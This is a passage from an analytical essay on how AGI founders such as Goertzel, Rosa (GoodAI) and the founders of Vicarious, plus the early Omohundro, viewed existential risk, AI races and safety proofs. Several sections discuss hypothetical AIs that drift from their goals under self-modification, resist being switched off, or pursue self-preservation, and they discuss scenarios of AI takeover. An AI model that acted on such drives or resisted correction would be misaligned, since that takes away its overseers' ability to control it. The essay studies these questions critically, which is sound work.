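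When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Goertzel took it as a more rigorous statement of the Scary Idea, although in 2010 he had named Bostrom among the thinkers who rejected that idea. He thought the case depended on whether the AGIs people actually build would be indifferent to humans. He said Bostrom had shown that they might be, but not that they probably would be. He complained that the book went from treating this as possible to treating it as likely. For instance, one chapter title asks whether doom is the default outcome, while no chapter asks the same about utopia.

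Goertzel's criticism of Bostrom's tone has some merit. But Bostrom could drop every hint that doom is likely and still recommend great caution, because people take precautions even against disasters that are unlikely to happen.

Goertzel also doubted that indifferent machines would necessarily harm people. He thought they might find somewhere better to be and leave humans alone, and that people could no more predict this than ants could predict what human settlers would do to their colonies. The comparison is not very reassuring, because people often destroy ants' nests without malice, just to build there.

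In 2025 he used the argument about random minds again, against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He wrote that people would create "mind children" that started with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans. This part of his case has hardly changed since 2010, and it doesn't depend on his own approach to AGI, so a company that builds language models could make the same argument.

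A reader of Goertzel's essay pointed out that he had overstated the book's thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares make their prediction about a superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques, but Goertzel wrote as though they thought beneficial AGI was impossible. He distrusts current techniques too. He doesn't think language models alone will lead to AGI, and he says he designed his Hyperon system differently partly to make good behaviour more likely. He could therefore accept much of what the book says about the large AI companies and still defend his own project, though the defence would be incomplete because his latest experimental agents contain a language model.

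### Are some goals too stupid for a superintelligence?

Goertzel also thinks very intelligent machines are unlikely to have very stupid goals. In 2012 he and Muehlhauser discussed a superintelligence whose goal was to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel felt this goal was somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser said he didn't know what that meant, and one reader wrote that Goertzel's intuitions weren't precise enough even to be wrong. Both men had defined intelligence as skill at achieving goals, and by that definition a goal can only be stupid by the standards of someone with different goals.

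Goertzel then argued more clearly that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so a real mind probably does much of its work through processes that its goals don't fully control. Such a mind might drift from one goal to another. If it could also revise its goals based on experience, he thought it would be very unlikely to end up with the Mickey Mouse goal. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this, and pointed out that the institute had none for the opposite.

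In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel turned the intuition into an "Interdependency Thesis", which he set against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He allowed that any pairing of intelligence and goal might be possible, but thought that in practice each level of intelligence goes with some goals far more often than with others. Three years later he noted, as a comparison, that the laws of thermodynamics allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, but that nobody worries about it.

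Goertzel's general point is sound, but his examples of goals that clever minds would outgrow are less convincing. Bostrom had imagined a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of π, and Goertzel replied that a superintelligence would very likely end up with some less idiotic goal. A reader answered that people already devote their working lives to π, proving theorems about it, inventing faster ways to compute it and building special supercomputers to do so. Another reader of Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue put the burden of proof on Goertzel, since he was claiming that we can infer something about a mind's goals from its power.

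Even if Goertzel is right about stupid goals, that would not be enough to make people safe. A superintelligence could abandon a goal involving Mickey Mouse, pursue physics instead and still have no use for humans. It would help if intelligent minds tended to become kind, and in 2025 Goertzel offered some evidence that they do. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals do. He added that language models already show a connection between intelligence and values, and that developers can influence the models' behavior through training.

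The comparison of animals is weak because mammals also nurse their young, which is at least as likely as intelligence to explain their warmth. Octopuses are clever but mostly solitary. Hawkins drew nearly the opposite lesson from his caring but not very clever hummingbird. The evidence from language models may even count against Goertzel. If developers can train one model towards quite different values without making it much more or less capable, that would support his hope that people can teach values to machines, but not his claim that values come with intelligence.

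Goertzel told Shapira that he had tried and failed to convince himself that a superintelligence would become compassionate even if it started out nasty.

This all rests on a disagreement about what intelligence is. In his first book, in 1993, Goertzel defined it as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and he still uses that definition as a guide when he builds things. By 2015 he thought it missed too much. He preferred open-ended intelligence, an idea from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, two researchers in Brussels. On their account, an intelligent system organises itself as it interacts with the world and keeps remaking its own goals. A machine that maximises one fixed reward forever would then be a peculiar special case, and the paperclip story would be a warning about one way of building AI.

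Here Goertzel's optimism rests on his integrative approach. OpenCog has explicit goals, and he says they govern it far more than goals govern any person. But many other processes run alongside them, and these can change the system's behaviour and eventually its goals. He suggests the programmers' original goals may only help get the system started. Someone who expects a superintelligence to be a single very powerful optimiser has no reason to accept this view, and Muehlhauser did not accept it.

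The same view creates a problem for Goertzel, because kind goals can drift as well as stupid ones. In his review of Bostrom, he agreed that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals would probably stop pursuing them if it could modify itself freely. He partly agreed that the goals it ended up with would have little in common with human values. He mostly rejected only the conclusion that this would probably end humanity. Given what he accepted, he has to believe either that the drift would be gentle or that the new minds would leave people room to live. He suggests building machines that are cooperative by nature, so that they stay open to correction as their goals change, but that nature would also have to survive the self-modification.

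His reply to Omohundro's argument for instrumental convergence has a similar weakness. Goertzel doesn't think powerful AGIs are very likely to compete, but he answered that if they did, the winners would probably be those that didn't care about preserving themselves or their goals, because they could design successors with complete freedom. This is a good reason to doubt that self-preservation is universal, but it doesn't offer people much reassurance, because they would then share the world with whichever machines were best at creating more powerful ones.

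### Can anyone prove that an AGI is safe?

The Singularity Institute wanted a proof that an AGI would be friendly before anyone built one. In 2010 Goertzel doubted that anyone could produce such a proof. He argued that a proof about an ideal computer might not hold for a real machine, which obeys the laws of physics, because physicists sometimes revise those laws. He added that no proof could rule out aliens who are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before they eat everyone.

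These objections would apply to almost any engineering proof. A proof that aircraft software never divides by zero also assumes that the hardware works and that no aliens interfere, but it is still useful. A proof about AGI could likewise remove one large danger, even if it left others.

Goertzel is more persuasive about the goal itself. A proof that a certain kind of machine will always pursue a particular goal is useful only if that goal captures what people mean by safety, and nobody knows how to write that down. He thinks people understand their own values mostly through empathy, habit and memory, which they can't easily put into words, let alone mathematics. Yudkowsky also thinks human value is too complex for a simple formula, but he concludes that people should solve the problem before they build AGI. Goertzel concludes that they should stop waiting for a formal solution.

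He also strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing resources would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He based this on neuroscience and on his own design work, including GOLEM, which he thought might be provably safe but would need far too much computing power to be practical. This doubt depends more on his paradigm than his others do, because a system made of many interacting methods is hard to predict. Someone with a simpler design in mind might hope for firmer guarantees.

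Even if Goertzel is right that nobody can prove an AGI safe, that doesn't answer the Scary Idea. If an AGI without a safety proof is almost certain to kill everyone, the lack of a proof is a reason never to build AGI. His doubts about proof support going ahead only if his other arguments show that an unproven AGI has a good chance of turning out well.

He has since returned to the mathematics himself, and told Shapira that he had spent much of the previous year studying whether an AI's goals stay the same when it rewrites itself. He found that a mind with very large resources will probably stay compassionate if it starts out that way and has the right design. His argument uses fixed-point theorems, which give conditions under which a process leaves some state unchanged. Here the process is self-modification, and the hope is that compassionate values survive each rewrite. It helps that a superintelligence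 could simulate the effects of changing its own code and reject any change that would spoil its goals.

Goertzel could not get the same assurance for a machine of roughly human intelligence. Such a machine can't model itself or the world well enough to check its changes in this way, and the mathematics gets more complicated when resources are limited. He said MIRI's researchers had run into a similar difficulty. He thinks the main obstacle is that nobody has a workable formal model of the human world to use in the proofs.

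So the guarantee does not cover the period between the first AGI and superintelligence, which Goertzel considers the most dangerous of all. If an early AGI's goals go wrong during that period, a theorem about compassionate superintelligences will not apply to its successors. He has reluctantly concluded that people will have to learn how to handle early AGI partly by experiment.

### The dangers Goertzel fears more

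In 2010 Goertzel wrote that he was much more worried about nasty people using early AGIs for massive destruction than about hard takeoffs. He admitted that his own plan to build and study early AGIs would create this danger. Some people might rush to turn an early AGI into a superhuman one to get ahead of everyone else, and that machine might then do terrible things on its own.

His list has grown since then. In 2015 he considered a terrorist group or a dictator using OpenCog's public code to build something deadly, but he suspected they would move more slowly than the worldwide community of developers. In 2025 he worried that automation would destroy jobs faster than new ones appeared. Countries that could not afford to support the unemployed might then face terrorism and authoritarian crackdowns, and early AGI would develop in those conditions.

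Goertzel told Shapira that even a machine well below human level could kill everyone. Faulty code with access to the most powerful weapons systems might be enough. He also described a race in which American and Chinese AGIs each had to modify themselves faster than the other to stay ahead. He was counting on caution to slow a takeoff, but neither machine could be that cautious without falling behind.

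Many of the people Goertzel argues with share these fears, which don't depend on open-ended intelligence or on OpenCog. The fears are in tension with his wish for the first human-level AGI to arrive soon, because he expects the most dangerous period to begin when it does.

### The cost of waiting

Goertzel wanted to hurry because many people die every day of diseases that an AGI might cure. In 2010, reversing his critic's remark about the Holocaust, he wrote that people who avoid building beneficial AGI because of speculative worries are "killing my grandma". He also thought that people might not survive the century's other technologies without an AGI's help, and that nobody was going to halt technological progress anyway.

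How persuasive the remark about his grandmother is depends on whose interests come first. In 2015 he acknowledged that it made a big difference to him whether a beneficial AGI arrived in 2030 or 2300, because he would probably still be alive in 2030. He accepted that a few centuries might not matter much for humanity as a whole. If hurrying raises the risk of extinction even slightly, it endangers everyone who might live later for the sake of people alive now.

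His claim that AGI would protect people from other dangers is stronger, because if he's right, waiting also carries a risk of extinction. But judging that claim requires comparing the risk with AGI to the risk without it. Shapira told Goertzel that if civilisation had an 80% chance of destroying itself this century, even a dangerous AGI might be worth the gamble, but if the chance were only 10%, it would make sense to proceed more carefully. Goertzel wouldn't give a figure for either risk. When asked for his probability of doom, he said π percent, because π is a nice number.

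Goertzel's refusal to invent a number is reasonable. However, he criticises his opponents for being confident without good evidence, and his own advice to press on also assumes that one unknown risk is smaller than another. He acknowledged this in 2012, when he told Muehlhauser he had a strong intuition that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but could argue only that it might. "In my case just like yours, reason is far weaker than intuition," he wrote.

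He thought the two intuitions still had different practical consequences. In a modern democracy, he told Muehlhauser, a rough hunch is often enough to start a project, but stopping somebody else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. That is true of most projects, but a company usually has to show the authorities that a new drug or nuclear reactor is safe enough before selling or running it. A machine that might kill everyone is more like a reactor than an ordinary software project.

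Goertzel also said that he would stop if someone gave him a rational argument that his work would most probably be destructive. Few people promise to abandon their life's work, but he set a very high threshold for doing so. A sound argument that OpenCog had a one in five chance of ending humanity would not be enough.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Goertzel did not sign, according to Mindplex's *Should we pause development of AI systems smarter than GPT-4* (2023). The following month, in *Don't Shut Down AI Development* (2023), he called for opening up AI development instead and accused the institute of paying too much attention to AI's risks and too little to its benefits.

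His case against the Scary Idea does not settle whether such a pause is wise, because someone can think AGI will probably go well and still want six months to prepare in case it doesn't. To oppose the pause, he has to rely on the downsides of delay or on his doubt that the world could enforce a pause fairly.

In the 2026 debate, Shapira asked Goertzel to imagine a dial that would speed up or slow down every AI research group in the world by the same factor. Goertzel said he would prefer a dial that favoured the right sort of development, but he would use this one to speed everyone up. He expects his own team to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government do, so he thinks doubling everyone's speed would not change who wins. But it would halve the time he has left to work out how to keep an early AGI's goals stable.

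## GoodAI and Vicarious: founders who backed work on safety

Marek Rosa also wants AGI soon, but he has said little about random minds or proofs of safety. In 2017 his Prague company, GoodAI, began working on the danger of an AI race. It held workshops and offered prizes for solutions while trying to build AGI itself.

### Why Rosa put AGI first

In 2018, Rosa told Tara Chklovski, who runs an education nonprofit, that whenever he thought about the future he came back to the idea that a great enough intelligence could help solve everything else. He saw no point in working on space travel, because AGI would solve it. "Maybe it's more risky," he said of AGI, but nothing else had as much potential.

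This is a good reason to think AGI is important, but a weaker reason to build it quickly. Rosa said he was drawn to problems with high risks and very high rewards. People can reasonably choose a career on that basis because they bear most of the risk themselves, but everyone else would share the risk of AGI.

In *Society for Resilient Civilization*, Rosa (2024) still described GoodAI's mission as developing AGI "as fast as possible" to help humanity and understand the universe.

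The company originally planned to teach a machine gradually. In *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, Rosa and Feyereisl define intelligence as the ability to acquire skills that make the search for solutions narrower, more varied and better aimed. Their machine would go through a curriculum in a simulated visual world, where each skill prepared it for later ones. When it failed a task, the researchers would change either its design or the lessons. On this view, chess is still an open problem because existing programs treat it in isolation and don't build on anything simpler they have learned.

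Rosa and Feyereisl recommend a curriculum mainly because it is efficient, since the machine would not have to discover every useful skill for itself. A curriculum could also make the machine safer, because its teachers could test each skill before moving on and teach it values along the way. But Rosa and Feyereisl's tests would show whether the machine could do a task, and would give little evidence of what goals it would pursue after training.

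Rosa did think about which goals were worth having. He suggested to Chklovski that people might vote for society's end goal instead of for politicians, then use simulations to find the policies that would best achieve it. He warned that even a very detailed simulation could be useless if it differed slightly from the real world. The voters might also leave something important out of the goal, as in the paperclip story.

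GoodAI came to the subject of races through the AI Roadmap Institute, which it founded to compare different groups' plans for reaching AGI. Rosa said the institute would collect both plans for building AGI and plans that covered how to keep humanity safe and what might happen in the years after AGI arrived.

### The Prague workshop

On 29 May 2017, six people met at GoodAI's office to discuss how an AI race might go wrong. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and Martin Holec from Masaryk University in Brno. The other four were from GoodAI or its institute.

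Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues set out the group's reasoning in *Avoiding the Precipice* (2017). They expected the first AGI's abilities to grow exponentially, making it hard for rivals to catch up with its owner. Developers who expected this might stop prioritizing safety work, which is slow and tedious, and release a powerful machine before it was safe.

The group's forecast resembles a hard takeoff, but the danger they describe doesn't require one. A company that believes the winner will take everything has the same reason to cut corners whether or not it is right.

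They treated AI companies, governments and rogue actors as the main decision-makers, and also considered investors and safety researchers. They drew two example roadmaps. One follows events before anyone has built AGI, and places the people, actions and risks beside the events they affect most. The other, which GoodAI had drafted before the meeting, begins just after a hypothetical company, C1, builds the first AGI, and branches each time C1 or someone else makes a decision. Traffic-light colours mark how good or bad each outcome is.

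The group spent most of its time on the period before AGI because it wanted to prevent a race rather than repair the damage afterwards. It offered the roadmaps only as vivid examples. Their branches had no probabilities, so nobody could use the roadmaps to work out which decisions mattered most.

One difficulty was that developers disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Afanasjeva and colleagues asked what plan would make sense if there were a 25% chance of AGI within 15 years and a 75% chance that it would take between 15 and 400 years. They also worried that if forecasters kept announcing AGI too early, others might stop believing them and underestimate the danger when it was real.

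They proposed starting with problems worth working on whether a company expects AGI in ten years or a hundred, such as understanding how an AI system reaches its decisions. This was sensible advice, but it left out dangers that had little counterpart in the products of 2017, such as a machine that resists being switched off.

The group also wanted cooperation to start where the stakes were low, for instance with companies training researchers together, so that trust could grow and new members could join an alliance step by step. They also proposed an "AI safety helpline" that would give anyone free and anonymous advice. A developer could ask for help without revealing a secret project to competitors. But the advisers wouldn't know whom they were helping, and good advice might give a reckless developer the confidence to carry on.

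Afanasjeva and colleagues recognised that some kinds of cooperation could make things worse. They cited a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which several teams race to build AGI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In that model, the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. For example, two teams that discover they are almost level each have a stronger reason to skimp on safety. GoodAI wanted developers to be open about their roadmaps, but competitors can also learn from a roadmap how far a company has got.

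The group was less convincing on motives. They thought any sensible developer would want to avoid harming humanity, and that even a malicious one would presumably want to avoid harming itself. That is probably true, but they feared a race in which developers underestimated the danger, and those developers would not think they were harming anyone.

### From avoiding a race to guiding one

GoodAI and its institute held another workshop in Tokyo on 13 October 2017. Its 14 participants included Rosa, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk. In their report on the meeting, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership no longer proposed avoiding a race. They wrote that competition is natural and can bring out the best solutions, so it might be better to guide the race and limit its harms. They planned to rename their forthcoming "AI Race Avoidance" competition.

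They thought the form AGI took would affect how dangerous the race became. A single AGI that kept improving itself could put its owner years ahead of everyone else. If AGI were instead a collection of narrow expert systems, different organisations might control different parts and none would dominate. Companies might also keep improving narrow AI without getting any closer to AGI.

In 2017 Rosa and colleagues assumed that companies were competing over narrow AI and talented researchers. They suggested that a widely recognised race to self-improving AGI might begin in about 15 years. Companies were openly racing towards AGI in less than half that time.

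Rosa and colleagues wrote that "at the moment people present a greater risk than AI itself". They wanted to avoid "fearmongering", which they thought could lead to excessive regulation, and they compared a badly designed rule to the prohibition of alcohol or gambling, which can drive the activity underground. A ban might push AGI work out of sight if a small group could build AGI with a few good ideas, but a project that fills a data centre is much harder to hide than a still.

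Their main aim was to make it "okay to come second". They argued that even a developer who expects to win might lose, and so has a reason to want rules that protect the losers. They suggested a thought experiment in which everyone writes the rules on the assumption that someone else will build AGI first. This is a good argument for agreeing on rules early, but it gets weaker as the race goes on, because a company with a clear lead has less reason to fear losing.

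### The "Solving the AI Race" competition

GoodAI opened its competition to the public on 18 January 2018. Rosa (2018), in *Launch of “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge*, asked for ways to deal with the dangers that developers would ignore safety to deploy AI sooner and that only a few people would benefit. The advisory board included people from Facebook, Microsoft, Tencent and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

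The prizes totaled $15,000. The competition was part of the General AI Challenge, for which GoodAI had promised $5 million over several years. An earlier round had asked programmers to build agents that learn gradually. *Solving the AI Race* (Afanasjeva 2018) gives the prize money for that round as $7,000. GoodAI paid about twice as much for ideas about the race as for the programming round, although $15,000 was 0.3% of the fund.

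Entrants could submit policies, analyses of the race or better ways of thinking about it, according to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*. They had until 18 May to send a summary of up to two pages and an optional longer paper, and they had to let GoodAI publish their work. GoodAI received 59 entries from 194 registrations in 41 countries.

GoodAI had originally planned to have industry leaders assess the ten best entries separately, to see whether companies would accept them. Instead, a single panel scored the shortlist from 0 to 3 on impact, feasibility, acceptability, ethics and novelty. GoodAI's *$15,000 of prizes for Solving the AI Race finalists* lists five judges: Rosa, the academics Danit Gal, Virginia Dignum and Roman Yampolskiy, and Rodolfo Rosini, a partner at the investment firm Zeroth.ai. An investor can judge to some extent what companies would accept, but the original plan would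 have asked industry leaders directly.

The panel gave $3,000 each to three entries and $2,000 each to three runners-up. One of the top prizes went to Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger for *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*. The paper distinguishes local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global solutions, which protect the world from every AI. Most safety research is on local solutions, but a company could align its own AGI perfectly and still leave everyone exposed to a dangerous one built by someone else.

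Turchin and Denkenberger sorted the global solutions by how many superintelligent AIs there would be. The world could try to have none, by banning AI or restricting something developers need. They counted about 200 chip factories and considered these the scarcest resource, but they suspected the world already had enough computers to build AGI. They thought a global ban would require a powerful world authority, which people would create only after a spectacular accident.

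Another option is one AI that stops anyone from building others. Goertzel had proposed an "AI Nanny", a system that would police dangerous AI worldwide without improving itself. Turchin and Denkenberger noted that a developer with a lead of several years could spend some of that time on safety, and they guessed that Google was one or two years ahead. But they warned that planning to control the world with the first AI would encourage countries to treat AI as a weapon. A third option is a network of many AIs that keep one another in check. Turchin and Denkenberger also discussed making humans part of the AI.

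Their survey is useful mainly as a list of options, and they say that including an option doesn't mean they support it. The survey also shows a gap in GoodAI's technical plan. Even if gradual teaching had produced a kind and reliable AGI, it would have been a local solution.

Ehrik Aldana won another of the top prizes for *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, an essay about when the United States and China would be likely to cooperate on AI. That depends on what each expects to gain or lose by keeping or breaking an agreement. Aldana considers the benefits and harms each side perceives, its ability to develop AI and how the two would share the results. Cooperation between states matters because a race between them could continue even if every company wanted to stop.

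The remaining top prize went to Kesavan Athimoolam, a freelancer who was trying to build brain-inspired AGI and doubted that deep learning would produce it. Among the runners-up, David Klimek, a business consultant, proposed a framework for managing the risks. The writer Morris Stuttard and a writing student, Anastasia Slabukho, proposed a guild of AI engineers.

Gordon Worley, also a runner-up, had a similar idea in *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* and worked out the incentives in more detail. Worley suggests that AGI developers form a self-regulatory organisation, as doctors and lawyers have done. It could inspect its members' work and certify their safety efforts.

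Worley imagines two companies that must each spend $1 trillion to develop AGI, for a market worth $4 trillion. If one develops it first, that company takes the whole market and profits $3 trillion, while the other loses its $1 trillion. If they tie, they split the market and profit $1 trillion each. They can agree to cooperate and aim for a tie, but either can secretly race. The table gives the profits in trillions of dollars.

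| | Company B races | Company B cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Company A races | A: +1, B: +1 | A: +3, B: −1 |
| Company A cooperates | A: −1, B: +3 | A: +1, B: +1 |

Whatever company B does, company A makes $2 trillion more by racing. The same is true for B, so both race, and ignoring safety is an easy way to get ahead. Worley concludes that a company would cooperate only if the penalties for racing exceeded $2 trillion. These penalties might include fines, public shaming and the forced shutdown of any AGI built in secret.

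Self-regulation also has a problem, because the companies in the table make the same profit when both race as when both cooperate. On these figures, they gain nothing by setting up an organisation to stop themselves racing. The harm falls on everyone else, and Worley includes it in a further version of the table by assigning an infinite loss to any outcome in which somebody races. Company leaders who believed those figures would want strict enforcement for their own sake, since they would die with everyone else, but they would also be much less likely to race in the first place.

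A voluntary association could hardly impose a $2 trillion fine. Worley accepts that states might have to enforce some of the penalties, and that an organisation of companies might need an intergovernmental partner because armies could be racing too. Worley also warns that the organisation could shut out qualified researchers or make it look as though more was being done about safety than was the case. The proposal is still valuable because it identifies how large the incentive to race could be and who would have to change it.

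The judges decided that no entry offered a complete and robust solution. Rosa (2018) said in *Solving the AI Race finalists* that the next round would probably use more concrete measures of success and test whether solutions held up. GoodAI does not appear to have run such a round, but Yampolskiy invited the entrants to submit papers to a journal issue on superintelligence.

### Policy work and technical research

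Almost all of GoodAI's known work on safety was about policy. In 2017 and 2018 it published the results of the competition and reports on its workshops in Prague and Tokyo and on another in Berlin. Rosa spoke about the ethics of AI at a summit in Prague, and Marek Havrda, the company's strategy adviser, was due to appear at one on AI regulation. In August 2018 GoodAI also helped to organise a large conference on human-level AI, where prize winners joined a panel on the AI race with people from the United Nations, the chipmaker Nvidia and the American military research agency DARPA.

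Technical safety research, by contrast, tries to make the machine itself behave well, for example by finding out what it has learned or making sure it accepts correction. GoodAI seems to have published little or none, although it was well placed to do such research. The Prague group had argued that safety researchers would achieve more with working prototypes than with theory alone, and GoodAI had a team building agents and a school to train them in. It could have tested, for instance, whether an agent that learned to follow a rule in an early lesson still followed it after many later ones.

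In 2017, GoodAI was one of the few companies that wanted to build AGI and publicly discussed how competition among them might endanger people. Even fewer were paying outsiders to suggest what to do about it, as GoodAI was. The amounts it paid were small compared with the $10 million Rosa had put into building AGI.

### Did GoodAI make the race worse?

GoodAI hosted workshops on the dangers of racing to build AGI, which is odd for a company that is trying to build AGI as fast as possible. In their report from Tokyo, Rosa and colleagues wrote that a race can develop whatever the competitors' motives are. One of their examples was a developer who wants to build AI as fast as possible to help humanity, which is almost exactly GoodAI's mission.

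In early 2018 Rosa was also working on an AGI design based on recursive self-improvement, according to the biography under his launch announcement. He and his colleagues thought this kind of AGI was the most likely to let one winner take everything.

Rosa does not seem to have answered the objection directly. He came closest when he argued that races start regardless of motives and that guiding them is better than trying to avoid them. If that is right, GoodAI could not have ended the race by dropping out. Rosa could also argue that developers are more likely to listen to a fellow developer than to an outside critic.

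That defence shows leaving would not have stopped the race, but GoodAI could still have made it worse by entering. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding another team can increase the danger because each team has more rivals to beat. Turchin and Denkenberger also list the number of teams among the factors that affect a race.

GoodAI's size is a better defence. It had about 20 researchers in 2018, so Google and Facebook are unlikely to have skipped safety tests for fear of it. But Rosa and colleagues had noted that small groups might supply the few key insights AGI needed, as Google's founders had done for internet search. Any realistic chance of GoodAI building AGI first gave its rivals a reason to hurry. The defence therefore works only if GoodAI had no such chance, which would make its mission unrealistic.

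Rosa could have reduced the tension by promising to give way under certain conditions. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. There is no sign that GoodAI made a similar promise. Outsiders can reasonably doubt whether a company would keep one, but it would have committed GoodAI to the idea that coming second is acceptable.

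### What Rosa says now

GoodAI later moved to language models, and Rosa's public writing came to focus on society as a whole. In his 2024 manifesto he proposed a "Society for Resilient Civilization", a loose group that anyone could join. He presented its technological optimism as an antidote to "AI doomism" and to the idea that economies should shrink. He wanted to stop a few organisations from monopolising AI, help people cope with losing their jobs, and encourage them to develop good character, drawing partly on Stoic philosophy.

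The manifesto puts far more weight on the concentration of benefits than on developers who neglect safety, the other danger in the 2018 competition. Rosa asked for independent controls on powerful AI projects, both public and private, to make sure that people use AI for good and that nobody monopolises it. He didn't include checking whether a machine was safe, though an independent inspector could also do that.

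Rosa also suggested judging every policy by whether it makes civilisation more resilient and keeps as many options open as possible. It's a good test, and it counts against his own hurry to build AGI. A delay of a few years would close off fewer options than human extinction, unless some other disaster came first. Anyone applying the test would have to compare those risks before deciding to build AGI as fast as possible.

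In October 2025 GoodAI published an essay on an "Authenticity Economy", a niche in which people could still earn a living after AI and robots had become better at arguably every job. In August 2026 it published "The Society of AI Persons", an essay on humans and AIs evolving together. The title suggests a different relationship from the one Rosa described in 2018, when he saw AGI mainly as a tool for solving other problems. If some AIs counted as persons, people would have to ask what they owed those AIs as well as how to control them.

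The drone business is harder to reconcile with GoodAI's earlier positions. In August 2017 GoodAI signed an open letter to the United Nations that it described as a call to ban "killer robots". Rosa was less sure that a ban would work. In a post about the Prague workshop, Rosa included "What if our enemies don't follow the ban?" among the open questions.

GoodAI now builds drones that can fly and explore indoors without a pilot, satellite navigation or a radio signal. The military use it mentions is "defense logistics", which need not involve weapons, so the company hasn't gone against the letter it signed. But a drone that needs no signal is hard to jam, which would also be useful in a weapon.

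GoodAI (2026) justified the project by writing that "this technology will exist, and the question is who builds it and where". The company would rather build it in Europe. It may be right that someone will build such drones anyway, and Europe has good reasons not to depend on foreign suppliers. But a company in America or China could use the same argument to justify going faster, and each would give the others another reason to hurry, which is the problem GoodAI's workshops had set out to solve.

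Rosa sees the drones as part of one long-term plan. In the biography on his website, he lists them with his games and software agents as ways to make civilisation "stronger, greater, and more resilient". He has not publicly given up on AGI, but he no longer seems to be working much on how rival developers could agree to slow down.

### Vicarious

Dileep George, the co-founder of Vicarious, gave a keynote at GoodAI's 2018 conference, according to GoodAI's *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018*. George had begun as a close collaborator of Jeff Hawkins. As a doctoral student at Stanford, he turned Hawkins's ideas about the neocortex into a mathematical model, and the two then co-founded Numenta.

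George and his Vicarious co-founder, Scott Phoenix, publicly supported work on AI safety, unlike Hawkins, who dismisses the extinction argument. In January 2015 both signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI, which called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, so that increasingly capable systems would do what people want. Many leading AI researchers also signed, including the founders of DeepMind.

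The signatures are evidence that George and Phoenix thought safety was a legitimate subject for research, but they don't show how worried the two men were. The letter did not claim that AI would probably cause a catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research and has often ridiculed fears of extinction, signed it too. Signing also didn't commit anyone to do the research or fund it.

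Phoenix said more about the benefits. In Freethink's *Meet the startup developing human-level artificial intelligence*, he said that the first human-level AI could help to cure cancer, invent fusion power and make space travel cheap, all within "hours or days". He thought such an AI might be the last technology anyone would need. According to Freethink, he and his team were mindful of the risks but expected a much better future.

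His timetable is hard to believe, at least for cancer. Hawkins's argument against a runaway applies here too, because doctors have to give a new treatment to patients and wait to see whether it works, and no amount of thinking shortens that wait.

If Phoenix were right, though, that a machine could solve in an afternoon a problem physicists had failed to solve for decades, it could also do a great deal of damage in that time, and its makers would have very little time to notice that its goals were wrong. Anyone who expects benefits that quickly has a strong reason to do the safety work beforehand.

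Vicarious had an unusual legal form that could have made caution easier. It was a flexible purpose corporation, a type of company that California introduced in 2012. Directors of an ordinary company may worry that shareholders will sue them for giving up profit. A flexible purpose corporation can write a social or environmental aim into its founding documents, and its directors can then pursue that aim even when it reduces profit. Vicarious could therefore have delayed a dangerous product with less fear of a shareholder lawsuit, but its legal form didn't require it to do so.

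At least one investor said he cared about the danger. Elon Musk told CNBC in 2014 that he had put money into Vicarious mainly to keep an eye on AI, not for the return. His stake may have let him see what the company was doing, but it didn't make the technology safer. In January 2015 Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for the kind of research its letter had called for, and the institute distributed the money to researchers elsewhere.

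Vicarious does not appear to have published any research of its own on AGI safety. Its best-known papers are about machines that learn from few examples. In 2017, George and his colleagues described a vision system that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters websites use to keep out automated programs. Some of this work might help with safety indirectly, because a model with understandable parts is easier to inspect than a large neural network. But the researchers' main aim was to make machines more capable with less data.

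George has spoken far more in public about how brains learn than about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so his signature is the clearest evidence of his views on safety while he ran Vicarious. Alphabet bought the company before either founder had to decide whether a human-level AI was safe enough to run.

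## Three founders who expected machines to have drives of their own

Hawkins thinks a machine will want only what somebody builds it to want. Steve Omohundro, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Loosemore all assumed an AGI would have motives, and asked how it would act on them. Omohundro concluded that almost any goal could make a machine dangerous unless its designers took precautions. Schmidhuber expects machines to follow their own interests and mostly ignore people. Loosemore thought the famous stories of machines gone wrong contradict themselves.

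### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro was trying to build self-improving AI himself. In September 2007, he told a conference in San Francisco that his company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on it (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro, 2007). The Singularity Institute ran the conference, and Omohundro sat on the institute's advisory board.

Omohundro thought self-improving systems would be predictable, even if people who understood one version might not understand the next. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he argued that every such system would correct its own mistakes, so all of them would end up making decisions in much the same way. The paper came out in February 2008 in a volume that Goertzel co-edited.

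One of the mistakes Omohundro had in mind was a circular preference. Someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley could keep driving between the three forever without ending up anywhere better. He also remembered a bird that attacked its own reflection in a shiny car bumper every day for a month. Evolution would eventually remove that habit from birds living among shiny bumpers, but only because they kept encountering the problem, whereas a self-improving machine could search for its weaknesses before anyone exploited them.

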